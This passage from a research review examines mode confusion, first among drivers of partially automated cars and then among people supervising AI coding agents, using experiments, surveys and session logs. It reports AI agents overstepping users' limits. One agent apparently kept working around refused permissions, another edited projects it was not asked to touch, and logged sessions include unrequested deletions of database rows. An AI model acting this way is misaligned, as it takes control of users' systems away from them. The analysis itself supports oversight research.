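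For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta about when they switched the systems off and when the systems switched themselves off. Some described "random" disengagements whose cause they did not know. The car can switch off assistance when it classifies the driver as inattentive, for example, and some participants said this had happened while they were supervising it.

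These drivers knew that the automation had stopped but were unsure why. Interviews cannot reveal the cases that matter most here, in which the automation stopped and the driver never noticed. The sample was also unusual. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants from online communities of Tesla enthusiasts, and of these participants, 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers. They probably know their cars better than most owners do.

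Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that none of the confusion in the studies by Endsley, Banks and Wilson led to a hazard. The studies show that ordinary drivers on real roads lose track of which mode the car is in, but the samples are small and nearly all the evidence comes from one make of car.

### Knowledge and behaviour as separate measures

Drivers report little trouble knowing which mode their car is in. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues asked drivers of such cars whether they always knew when the car was in partially automated mode. The average answer was 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. This can be consistent with the road studies, since a driver can know the mode on nearly every trip and still be wrong on a few. Drivers may also be unaware of their mistakes, like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator.

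Drivers can also become more confident as their performance falls. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* reports on a simulator study in which people using automation rated their own awareness higher than manual drivers rated theirs, although their driving did not show greater awareness.

Kurpiers and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring mode awareness in two parts, which they call pillars. The knowledge pillar is a five-part questionnaire about the driver's mental model of the assistance systems. It combines the driver's own ratings with questions that have right and wrong answers. For the behaviour pillar, the researchers track where drivers look and how they drive, and compare this with what each mode requires.

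Questionnaire answers and observed behaviour can each mislead on their own. Suppose a driver answers every question about level 2 and level 3 correctly, then spends half a minute reading messages while the car is at level 2. The answers rule out the possibility that the driver thinks level 2 allows this. But the driver may still believe that the car is at level 3, or may know that it is at level 2 and read the messages anyway. Another driver may watch the road without a break, which is correct at level 2, but a nervous driver who had no idea of the mode would do the same.

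In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) criticise the many studies in which researchers attribute behaviour that suits the active mode to mode awareness and behaviour that doesn't to mode confusion, although either can have other causes. Like Mumaw and Billman, they recommend combining measures. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that reaction times are ambiguous too, because a driver who takes over late may be tired or distracted.

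In *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness*, Forster, Geisel and colleagues (2020) let drivers in a simulator work on a side task whenever they felt safe doing so, under level 2 and level 3 automation. They expected both interface design and practice to affect how much of the task drivers did. As a group, drivers did more of it at level 3, where the car is responsible, and did more as they gained practice. The measure is much less informative about any single driver, because someone who ignores the task at level 3 may think the car is at level 2 or may find the task dull.

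The same difficulty arises when researchers test a new mode display. SWOV's *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, from a project the Dutch road safety institute took part in, presents an interface for cars that pass through several automation modes in a single trip. It defines mode awareness as understanding both the mode and the responsibilities that come with it. By that definition, getting drivers to look at a display more often isn't enough to show that it works. The pilots who looked straight at a mode label and did nothing are a reason to ask for stronger evidence, such as a correct answer about who is steering. A researcher can freeze the scene in a simulator to ask, although this interrupts the drive, but can't do the same on a real motorway.

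Researchers have not settled on a standard method for measuring mode awareness. In April 2026, Plum and Shi presented *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* as work in progress.

### Inferring the believed mode from the driver's gaze

A car records its own mode exactly, so detecting mode confusion only requires knowing which mode the driver thinks the car is in. If software could estimate that belief from the driver's eyes, it could raise an alarm whenever the belief was wrong, without asking the driver anything.

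The idea rests on a difference in where people look. When people steer, they look mostly at the road ahead, since the eyes guide the hands. When the car is driving, they look around more. Schnebelen, Charron and Mars (2021), in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, tested whether this difference is large enough to reveal the mode. They divided the driver's view into 13 areas and calculated two sets of figures: the share of time the eyes spent on each area and how often they moved from one area to another. A statistical model then estimated from these figures whether the driver or the car was driving, and it did best when it used both sets.

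Schnebelen and colleagues were estimating the car's actual mode, which is already available from the car. Haghzare, Campos and Mihailidis (2024) did the same kind of classification in *Classifying Older Drivers' Gaze Behaviour during Automated versus Non-Automated Driving*, but their purpose was to take "a preliminary step towards detecting mode confusion". They had outlined the larger plan in *Towards A Framework of Detecting Mode Confusion in Automated Driving* (2020), using data from older drivers as examples.

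The inference from gaze to belief takes four steps:

1. Record drivers' gaze while the car is known to be in manual or automated mode.
2. Train a classifier to tell from the gaze data which of the two modes the car was in.
3. Apply the classifier to new gaze data, and treat its answer as the mode the driver believes is active.
4. Compare that answer with the car's actual mode, and treat a mismatch as possible confusion.

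The argument depends most on the third step. The classifier learns how gaze varies with the actual mode, using drives in which the driver presumably knew which mode was active. Detecting confusion means applying it to drivers who are wrong about the mode, and the training data included no such cases. It will work on them only if gaze depends more on the mode the driver believes is active than on the actual driving task. That is plausible for a driver who thinks the car is steering and looks around freely. It is less plausible once the car starts to drift, because the drift will draw the driver's eyes back to the road.

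An accuracy figure for the second step therefore measures only how well the software recognises the mode of drivers who know it. To measure how well it recognises a driver who is wrong about the mode, researchers would have to cause confusion on purpose, for instance by switching off the steering assistance without warning in a simulator, and then ask the drivers what they had believed.

Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms, because at any given moment most drivers are probably right about the mode. In an invented example, a classifier checks 1,000 moments, the driver is wrong about the mode in 10 of them, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the driver is confused. It would flag 9 or 10 of the moments of confusion and about 50 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. Checking several moments in a row would remove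 some random errors, but not those caused by a driver's habits.

Gaze also changes for reasons unrelated to the mode. In the Canberra trial, drivers on the test track looked away from the road more when they used the assistance. On public roads they kept their eyes mainly on the road with or without it, so the difference a classifier needs may shrink in real traffic. While the drivers worked on a mental task, their gaze narrowed towards the centre of the road. Because this is also typical of manual driving, a classifier could mistake a driver who is lost in thought under automation for one who believes they are steering.

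A match between gaze and mode is also weak evidence of what the driver believes. A driver using level 2 assistance might watch the road because a passenger is frightened, whatever the driver believes about the mode.

In 2019, Janssen and others proposed a more careful way to handle this uncertainty, which van der Ploeg and colleagues summarise. The method treats the car's mode and the person's belief as a pair that changes over time, like the cells of the table above, and uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating a state that cannot be observed directly. The model can give a probability for each belief instead of a single answer, and can take account of recent events, such as an accidental tug on the wheel. But someone still has to specify how belief is linked to behaviour, and there is little data on confused drivers to estimate this from.

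### The Tesla recall and the rules on displays

Regulators have treated mode confusion as a safety problem even without a reliable way to measure it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The recall report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes two ways drivers could raise the risk of a crash. They could stop supervising the car, or they could fail to recognise that Autosteer had been cancelled or was not engaged, which is a form of mode confusion.

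Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars a software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended Autosteer for people who repeatedly failed them. The attention checks deal mainly with drivers who stop supervising. A check that runs only while Autosteer is on may not help a driver who wrongly thinks it is on, so the more prominent alerts and simpler controls matter more for that driver.

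NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and published an analysis of crashes, 467 of which it sorted into three groups. One group consisted of 111 crashes in which the car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer. Wilson and others saw the same sequence on the highway, but in their study someone in the passenger seat spoke up. Not all of the 111 drivers were necessarily confused, because some may have realised at once that Autosteer was off but had no time to correct the car's course.

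That same month, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency cited crashes in cars that had already received the update, and was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In 2026, Mohammad and colleagues cited NHTSA's 2024 findings when they linked mode confusion with fatal crashes.

NHTSA acted after the cars were on the road, but in countries that use type approval, an authority checks a model before it can be sold. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems" and requires the car to show the driver whether the system is active or on standby. A British government evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, explains that these systems can manage speed and steering for long periods while the driver remains fully responsible. Some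 can also start a manoeuvre by themselves, while others wait for the driver to confirm it, so a driver cannot tell from the label "active" that the car is about to change lanes.

The Dutch transport ministry is considering whether type approval should also test how car and driver interact, and it commissioned van der Ploeg and colleagues to study how to do this. They adapted SOTIF, an international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. In one of their examples, a driver means to switch on hands-free steering but presses the button next to it. The display gives no visible feedback, so the driver wrongly believes that hands-free steering is on and lets go of the wheel. The car then drifts into the car beside it, even though no part has failed.

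Their method starts with the finished car and documents that an authority can reasonably obtain, such as the owner's manual. It cannot show how many drivers will make mistakes, and neither can Degani's comparison of a machine with the user's idea of it.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A driver's false belief about who is steering rarely lasts long, because a car that nobody steers leaves its lane within seconds, and either the driver notices or there is a crash. The 51-year-old could feel through the wheel whether the car was steering. An agent's user has no comparable physical cue, and can be wrong about the agent's permissions for hours while it does only what they would have approved anyway.

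Drivers and users of agents also usually differ in which mistake is dangerous. Drivers come to harm when the car's system is doing less than they think. An agent that is doing less than its user thinks is typically waiting at a prompt, which wastes time. The damage happens when the agent is permitted to do more than the user thinks.

It is also harder to infer what users believe about the mode from an agent's logs than to infer what drivers believe from where they look. At level 2 a driver must always watch the road, so a long look away is at least a sign that something is wrong. An agent's user may go to lunch in either auto or manual mode, so slow replies and long absences are consistent with almost any belief about the mode.

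A driver also has only one car to keep track of, so the driving studies don't cover the mistake of mixing up the modes of several agent runs. Someone who returns to a desk after three hours may find several runs under way, one started in plan mode on a laptop and another in auto mode from a phone. They may have known each run's mode when they started it but no longer remember which run is in which mode.

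## Experiments and surveys with people who supervise AI agents

Six studies from 2026 examine people who supervise AI agents, which reduces the need for analogies with cockpits and cars. Most are about how closely people check what an agent does, which is separate from whether they know its mode.

### A dangerous command among the approval prompts

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code partly because it believed people pay too little attention to approval prompts. To test this, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the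 text had changed.

Anthropic reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) blocked the command. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers blocked only six of the 116 that the classifier would have allowed, and neither blocked the other 110.

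Anthropic published these figures to support its own product, in the article that announced the new default. The article includes no examples of the dangerous commands and no figure for how often testers refused harmless ones. Each tester saw only one replaced prompt, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people rather than tracking anyone's attention over time. If the researchers chose at random when to replace a prompt, the number of earlier prompts probably caused the fall. Otherwise, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

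Testers may also have approved destructive commands because they knew the commands could not hurt anything in a test environment. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts, but most of those requests are probably harmless.

The experiment measured whether testers paid attention to a request, not what they believed about the mode. They had good reason to know that the agent was asking before it acted, because every prompt reminded them. But some may have seen no point in reading carefully because they wrongly assumed that the software removed dangerous commands before showing a prompt. The vendor recorded only the decision, which would be the same whether the tester was inattentive, held that false belief or correctly judged the environment to be safe.

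The result makes it more plausible that users accidentally choose a prompt option that changes the mode, since someone who overlooks a dangerous command could also overlook the option's wording. But people who click out of habit usually pick the same option each time, so the risk is greatest when a familiar option's effect has changed.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Users who set rules in advance can think about them calmly, before the agent starts interrupting with prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people better than prompts do. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. The day's stated goals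 required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, actions the user had not asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

Some participants approved or refused every action. Others worked with automated review, in which a language model had already approved eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The rest wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

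| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the assistant asked |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, participants with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The gap with automated review was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rules group late in the study without random assignment, but among those assigned at random, the gap with participants who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

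The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule that allowed them.

When prompted, people with rules said yes more often to all seven overreach actions, and the reason for this is less clear. For example, 17 of 23 agreed to let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 people who had to review every action. Part of the difference could come from who saw the prompts. Anyone who had chosen "never" for private information received no prompt about it, so those who did were more open to the idea. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the rules group also let through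 more overreach in total, even counting everything that "never" rules blocked.

Alternatively, participants may have thought the assistant had checked each request against their rules, so that a prompt meant the request was acceptable. This would be a false belief about what "ask me first" does. Yan did not collect participants' reasons and so could not confirm this explanation.

The approvals are not evidence that people misunderstood their rules, because "ask me first" leaves the decision to the user. Participants did approve 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do. But they may have changed their minds once they saw the details, which is different from being wrong about what the assistant was allowed to do.

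Participants seem more likely to have misunderstood what the assistant would do when no rule covered an action. Five of the 18 actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. Sixteen participants had chosen "ask me first" for all four categories, and some of them may have expected the assistant to ask before doing anything. The screen marked the uncovered actions as handled automatically, which could have corrected that belief, but only after the first one had run. To learn whether participants held this belief, Yan would have had to ask them beforehand whether the assistant would check with them before changing the calendar.

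Participants rated how clearly they understood what each decision allowed or denied. Their ratings did not differ reliably between the three designs, and they reported feeling highly in control in all of them, including the one that allowed the most overreach. A participant who was mistaken about actions that a decision did not cover could still have honestly given the top rating for understanding.

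A user who understands a rule can still be wrong about what an agent is permitted to do if the software applies the rule badly. Yan also built a program that connects plain-language rules to real tools. It uses a language model to decide, from a tool's name and description, whether the tool can delete, send, spend and so on. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one category of action, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary tools may be lower. The participants' results do not depend on this program, because Yan fixed the category of each action in advance.

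Participants took about 11 minutes on average to complete the study, and their decisions involved no real money or private data. People might write stricter rules for an assistant with access to their own bank account, or refine them after a few unwelcome purchases.

### What developers say they understand

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0 percent said they fully understood how their agents behave, 24.3 percent said they partly understood and 0.9 percent said they did not understand at all. But almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

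The researchers warn against comparing the two groups directly. Survey respondents picked from a list, while interviewees spent at least half an hour answering questions that could expose gaps in their knowledge. Some of the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator likewise discovered such gaps only when someone asked about a particular case. The survey figure is therefore better evidence of how confident respondents were than of how much they knew.

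In the same survey, 62.6 percent doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At least a third of respondents must have both claimed full understanding and doubted the agent's own account. These answers are compatible, since someone who understands language models well has good reason to distrust their reports. But "understanding agent behaviour" is broad, and a respondent could sincerely claim it without knowing which commands the current mode allows.

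Most respondents worked out what an agent had done by checking afterwards. Nearly three quarters reviewed its changes by hand, and two thirds read its logs or its displayed reasoning. They could learn little from these checks about what the agent was permitted to do. If an agent only edited files, for example, the changes would look the same whether or not it was also permitted to delete a database.

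Some of the interviewees' experiences come closer to mode confusion. One participant approved an action, and the agent did something the participant hadn't expected. Salerno and colleagues give no further details, so the prompt may have described the action poorly, the participant may have misread it, or the approval may have covered more than the participant realised.

The same participant was debugging with Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After the participant refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The participant felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do".

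This has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have switched to actions that never needed approval in that mode, in which case the participant was right about the mode but wrong to expect that refusing a request ruled out other ways of reaching the same goal. The mode may also have changed without the participant noticing, or the software may have failed to enforce it. A log of the session's settings and actions could show which happened, but the participant could not tell from what was visible at the time whether the agent was still respecting the refusals.

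Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. This person apparently knew what the agent could reach and was surprised only by what it did. A third found individual prompts easy to understand but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after bypassing permissions. Someone else wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. People do not usually ask for such a display if they can easily find the answer, so this person may have been unsure which permissions were active.

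The survey's design may have left out some of the most confused users. Before the questions on permissions, the researchers asked whether respondents had noticed agents requesting permission. Those who answered "no" skipped the rest, which left 107 of the 115. They may have used modes in which agents rarely ask, or seen prompts without recognizing them as requests for permission. It would have been useful to ask them which mode they thought they were using.

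### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In the Salerno survey, 47.7 percent of developers reported reading approval prompts carefully, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed familiarity, deadlines and the number of requests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers, found that carelessness about prompts was common even among developers who were careful with their agents' code. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did so, a difference too small to rule out chance.

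The survey covered seven types of action. The share of respondents who often approved requests without much thought was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 percent, and highest for accessing the internet or connected tools, at 36 percent. Quick approval can be sensible for some requests, such as a familiar command in a test folder, which carries little risk.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed this adjustment because heavy users might both hear about more problems and tire of more prompts.

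Developers who granted their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without looking closely. Those who inspected the exact changes to the code, however, were more careful about several types of sensitive action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve, although the survey cannot show whether inspecting changes makes anyone more careful.

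These answers are hard to interpret without knowing the respondents' permission states. The survey did not ask about allow rules, which let chosen actions run without a prompt. A developer with broad allow rules might truthfully report rarely approving actions without reading them, because few prompts appear. Another might count every automatic action as an approval without review. The first developer could be taking more risk than the second despite giving a more reassuring answer.

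The researchers also kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding most of the rest because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. The main findings pointed in the same direction in both groups they recruited, so leftover junk responses are less likely to have produced them.

The most useful result for mode confusion is that checking an agent's code is separate from checking its actions. A developer's careful comments on the code are weak evidence that they noticed which actions they had approved. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64 percent often approved some actions without close review, so more than a quarter must have done both. These respondents may know that the agent asks first and still get little protection from approving its requests.

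### Following an agent while it works

A user who ignores the mode label might still notice a change in permissions by watching what the agent does. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that the developers they interviewed rarely watched. In July and August 2025, they spoke to 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers put most of their effort into planning the work with the agent beforehand and reviewing it afterwards. They often broke work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, which left little reason to monitor it.

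Wu and colleagues got a different answer a year later, when 57 percent of their respondents said they watched an agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The interviews and the survey covered different people and agents, and neither team observed anyone at work. "Watching" can mean anything from reading each command to glancing at a second screen.

The interviews also show how people can end up in a mode they never chose. One developer used "agentic mode" because it was the default and had barely looked at the settings. Another used an agent that a different team had configured. Such users may have no belief about many of the agent's permissions until something prompts them to form one. They would also have trouble noticing when a vendor or administrator changes a default, because they never learned the old one.

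Several developers in these interviews relied on the agent's plan when they reviewed its work, assuming it accurately described what the agent had done. This could mislead someone who has just left plan mode, because approving a plan may put the agent in a mode that permits many steps beyond those it intended. A reviewer who checks the result against the plan could miss an extra action, and may never learn that the agent was allowed to take it.

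People who do watch an agent often struggle to follow what they see. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied short waits, in which an agent works for between 15 seconds and several minutes. Ten of the 12 daily users they interviewed often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found its running commentary hard to read. One said, "I don't know what it's doing." Another regularly missed the moment when the agent finished, even while watching for it. Someone in that position can easily miss a small change in a mode label too.

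Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's own chat. It reads the agent's work as it happens, lists decisions the user's request left open, and answers questions. Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without, either generating videos or building a small web tool. They spent 35 percent of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13 percent with it.

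With Sidecar, participants felt more involved in the agent's work but also found the work more mentally demanding. Six discovered unwanted decisions before the agent finished, and many paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. Sidecar listed decisions about the product, such as how to calculate the number of dishes for a party, so a user could keep track of all of them and still not know whether the agent needed approval to delete a file.

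Sidecar is relevant to modes because it could not change the work, so participants could discuss half-formed ideas there without the risk of triggering changes. Two participants said that with ordinary agents they had to make clear that they were only thinking aloud, because otherwise the agent might start changing things. One of them would type an instruction not to start coding, which the agent might not obey.

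This arrangement separates talking from acting by giving each its own text box instead of using a setting. The Cursor user whose "let's use it" started a whole plan had typed a remark into a box that also accepted orders. With two boxes, users can tell whether the agent might act by which box they are typing in. They could still type an order into the wrong one, but a remark typed in Sidecar cannot lead directly to file edits, because the user has to send an idea to the main agent before that agent can act on it. The experiment did not test whether this reduces mode errors, and participants had only about 15 minutes with each task.

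### Beliefs about the mode remain unmeasured

None of these six studies compared the mode users believed an agent was in with its actual mode, so they give no estimate of how often users are mistaken or how long a false belief lasts. They also don't show whether users notice when a default changes, a pause in auto mode ends, or work moves to another device.

The missing comparison matters for design because the same behaviour can need different remedies. Suppose two users approve a dangerous command. The first is tired of prompts, and fewer or better-chosen prompts might help. The second reads each prompt but believes a classifier has already checked the command, when the session is in manual mode and no classifier is running. Fewer prompts would not help the second user, who needs to know that theirs is the only check.

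Researchers could add a comparison to studies like these with little extra work. In an experiment, they could change the mode in some sessions and question participants as Sarter and Woods questioned their pilots. In a survey, they could replace "do you understand your agent?" with questions that have right answers, such as whether plan mode lets the agent run a command without asking. The survey would be harder to mark than the experiment because the right answer in Claude Code depends on the version and on whether auto mode is available, so the researchers would also need each respondent's settings.

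## What records of real agent sessions show

Session records come from people's ordinary work with agents, whereas experiments and surveys put people in situations that a researcher has set up. There are also enough records to include events that a study of a hundred people would probably miss. But nobody asked these users what they believed, so any evidence of mode confusion has to come from what they typed and did.

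### What a session record contains

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 session records from developers who had installed Entire.io's logging tool and agreed to publish their logs. The tool saves each session with the code it produced. The sessions cover more than 700 public projects and eight widely used agents, and 69 percent of the sessions come from Claude Code. The logs mark where a user interrupted the agent.

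Baumann and colleagues do not list the permission mode among their fields, although the original transcripts may contain more than their tables do. The log still shows some mode changes, because it records when an agent in Claude Code enters plan mode and when it presents a plan and asks to leave. The dataset has 2,966 requests to leave plan mode but only 608 actions that enter it. Users can also enter plan mode by pressing a key, which is not an agent action, and an agent may present another plan after the user rejects one. An analyst who relied on the agent's actions alone would therefore miss many of the times a session entered plan mode.

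Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported using SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files. They describe the records as messages and actions, again without a permission mode. Early SpecStory exports do not identify the agent, and 44 percent of the 20,574 sessions lack this information, so an analyst cannot look up which modes the product offered in those sessions.

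Anthropic evidently stores the permission mode, since it reports how many sessions start in bypass mode. But its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) relied on Claude to classify conversations that privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading. Outside researchers can read the public conversations but may not know which mode a session was in.

None of these records shows what was on the user's screen. SWE-chat leaves out images that users attached to their messages, so a screenshot of a wrong mode label would be missing. Records can also contain text that the user never wrote or saw, so someone reading them later could easily overestimate what the user knew. Software inserts some messages in the user's place, and Baumann and colleagues had to remove these before analysing what people ask agents to do. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at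 Meta that sends correcting instructions to a coding agent without showing them to the user.

### What users approve and what they allow in advance

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of approval prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. It infers that people examine plans but approve prompts without examining them. The two kinds of request may differ too much to support this inference. A prompt often concerns one routine command, while a plan contains many choices that the user might want to change. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one. The experiment with paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, is stronger evidence of inattention.

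The plans may matter more for mode confusion. If users reject 39 percent of them, they presumably accept the rest, and each acceptance also sets the agent's next mode. Anthropic does not report which modes users picked when they accepted a plan or whether they expected prompts afterwards.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. In terminal sessions that start this way, plan mode does not block edits. The figure therefore roughly indicates how many sessions could lead someone to believe wrongly that plan mode is blocking edits, but not how many of those sessions used plan mode or how many users knew about the exception.

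Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. In that figure, someone who once chose "don't ask again" for a single kind of command counts the same as someone who works in bypass mode every day.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow a whole programming language, which has nearly the same effect. If these are shares of all active terminal users, 48 percent had a very broad rule. If they are shares only of those with a rule, about 24 percent did. Anthropic does not make clear which is meant. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode and restores them in manual mode, so at least roughly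 a quarter of terminal users could have lost a check by switching to manual. These users wrote the rules themselves, but a settings file does not show whether they still remember them.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in different modes, using sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious each harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

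Both figures are probably much higher than for ordinary sessions, because the software had already selected these sessions. People may also choose different modes for different work, which could explain part of the gap. The explicitness grade nearly measures whether the user authorised the action, but it depends on what the user typed. A user who never asked for a deletion may have approved it at a prompt without reading it, or may have wrongly expected a prompt that an allow rule had switched off.

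### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The autonomy study grouped Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for those who had reached 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one user message and the work the agent does in response.

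Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise agents. Beginners approve each action, so they can refuse an unwanted one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this explanation, they know the agent will not ask for approval. But interruptions would also increase if some of them had forgotten they had turned the prompts off and were surprised by what the agent did.

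The most experienced users in the study were also unusually frequent users. The study covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. This group therefore excludes occasional users, who have more time to forget a setting between sessions.

### Why users interrupt an agent

If a user stops an agent that has started to change the structure of a database, the log up to that moment doesn't show why. The user may have expected a permission prompt and been surprised when none appeared. They may have known that the agent wouldn't ask and been watching for this step. Or they may have decided that they no longer wanted the change. Only in the first case was the user wrong about the agent's permissions.

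Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32 percent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). In other cases, they had received enough help to continue alone (7 percent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 percent) or had changed their requirements (5 percent).

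This list does not include surprise at a missing prompt. Such cases could be among the corrections or in the remaining third of interruptions, for which Anthropic gives no reasons. Claude also inferred the reasons from the conversation, which is difficult when a user stops the agent without explaining.

Interruptions also reveal little about long runs, because users can interrupt only while they are paying attention. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who wrongly expects the agent to wait at a prompt, and leaves it alone for that long, will not be there to stop it.

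The agent's own questions could also mislead users about the mode. When Claude stopped on its own, it was asking for approval or confirmation in 11 percent of cases. A user who sees several such questions might conclude that the mode requires them, even when the model chose to ask. It is unclear how often agents ask. Anthropic found that Claude stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted. The studies cover different users and may have counted questions differently.

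In 14.7 percent of interrupted turns in SWE-chat, the agent's last action was a request to leave plan mode, although such requests make up 0.1 percent of all actions. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code.

Many of these interruptions may be rejected plans. Anthropic tells users to press Escape to leave plan mode without approving a plan, and the log may record that as an interruption. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The dataset has 229,000 user messages and an interruption rate of 4.5 percent, which implies about 10,000 interruptions, or about 7,000 counting only Claude Code's share of the sessions. Between 1,000 and 1,500 of these would have come at the end of planning, which is a third to a half of the 2,966 plans that agents presented. Anthropic's rejection rate of 39 percent falls within that range. If this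 explanation is right, these users were answering a request for approval, so they can hardly have been reacting to an agent that surprised them by not asking.

### Pushback after the agent has finished

Users object more often after the agent has finished than while it is working. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns. Baumann and colleagues define pushback as a correction, a rejection such as "undo that", or a report that something does not work.

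This definition covers much more than complaints about permissions. A change of mind counts as a correction, and a report of a failing test counts even if the agent did only what the user wanted. The definition would group a user who wrote "I never said you could edit that" with one who corrected a file name.

A small language model labelled the messages after reading the conversation up to that point. On 100 messages that two people had also labelled, it was right about whether a message was pushback 79 percent of the time, so the true rate of pushback could be well above or below 46 percent. The two people had agreed with each other on 94 percent of the messages they labelled independently.

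The sessions came from 589 people, and about 16 percent of the sessions came from Entire.io's own project. When a developer throws away everything the agent produced, the log is lost too, and the session never enters the dataset. This could exclude some of the worst surprises, such as an agent rewriting half a project while the user thinks it is only planning.

### Breaches of users' constraints

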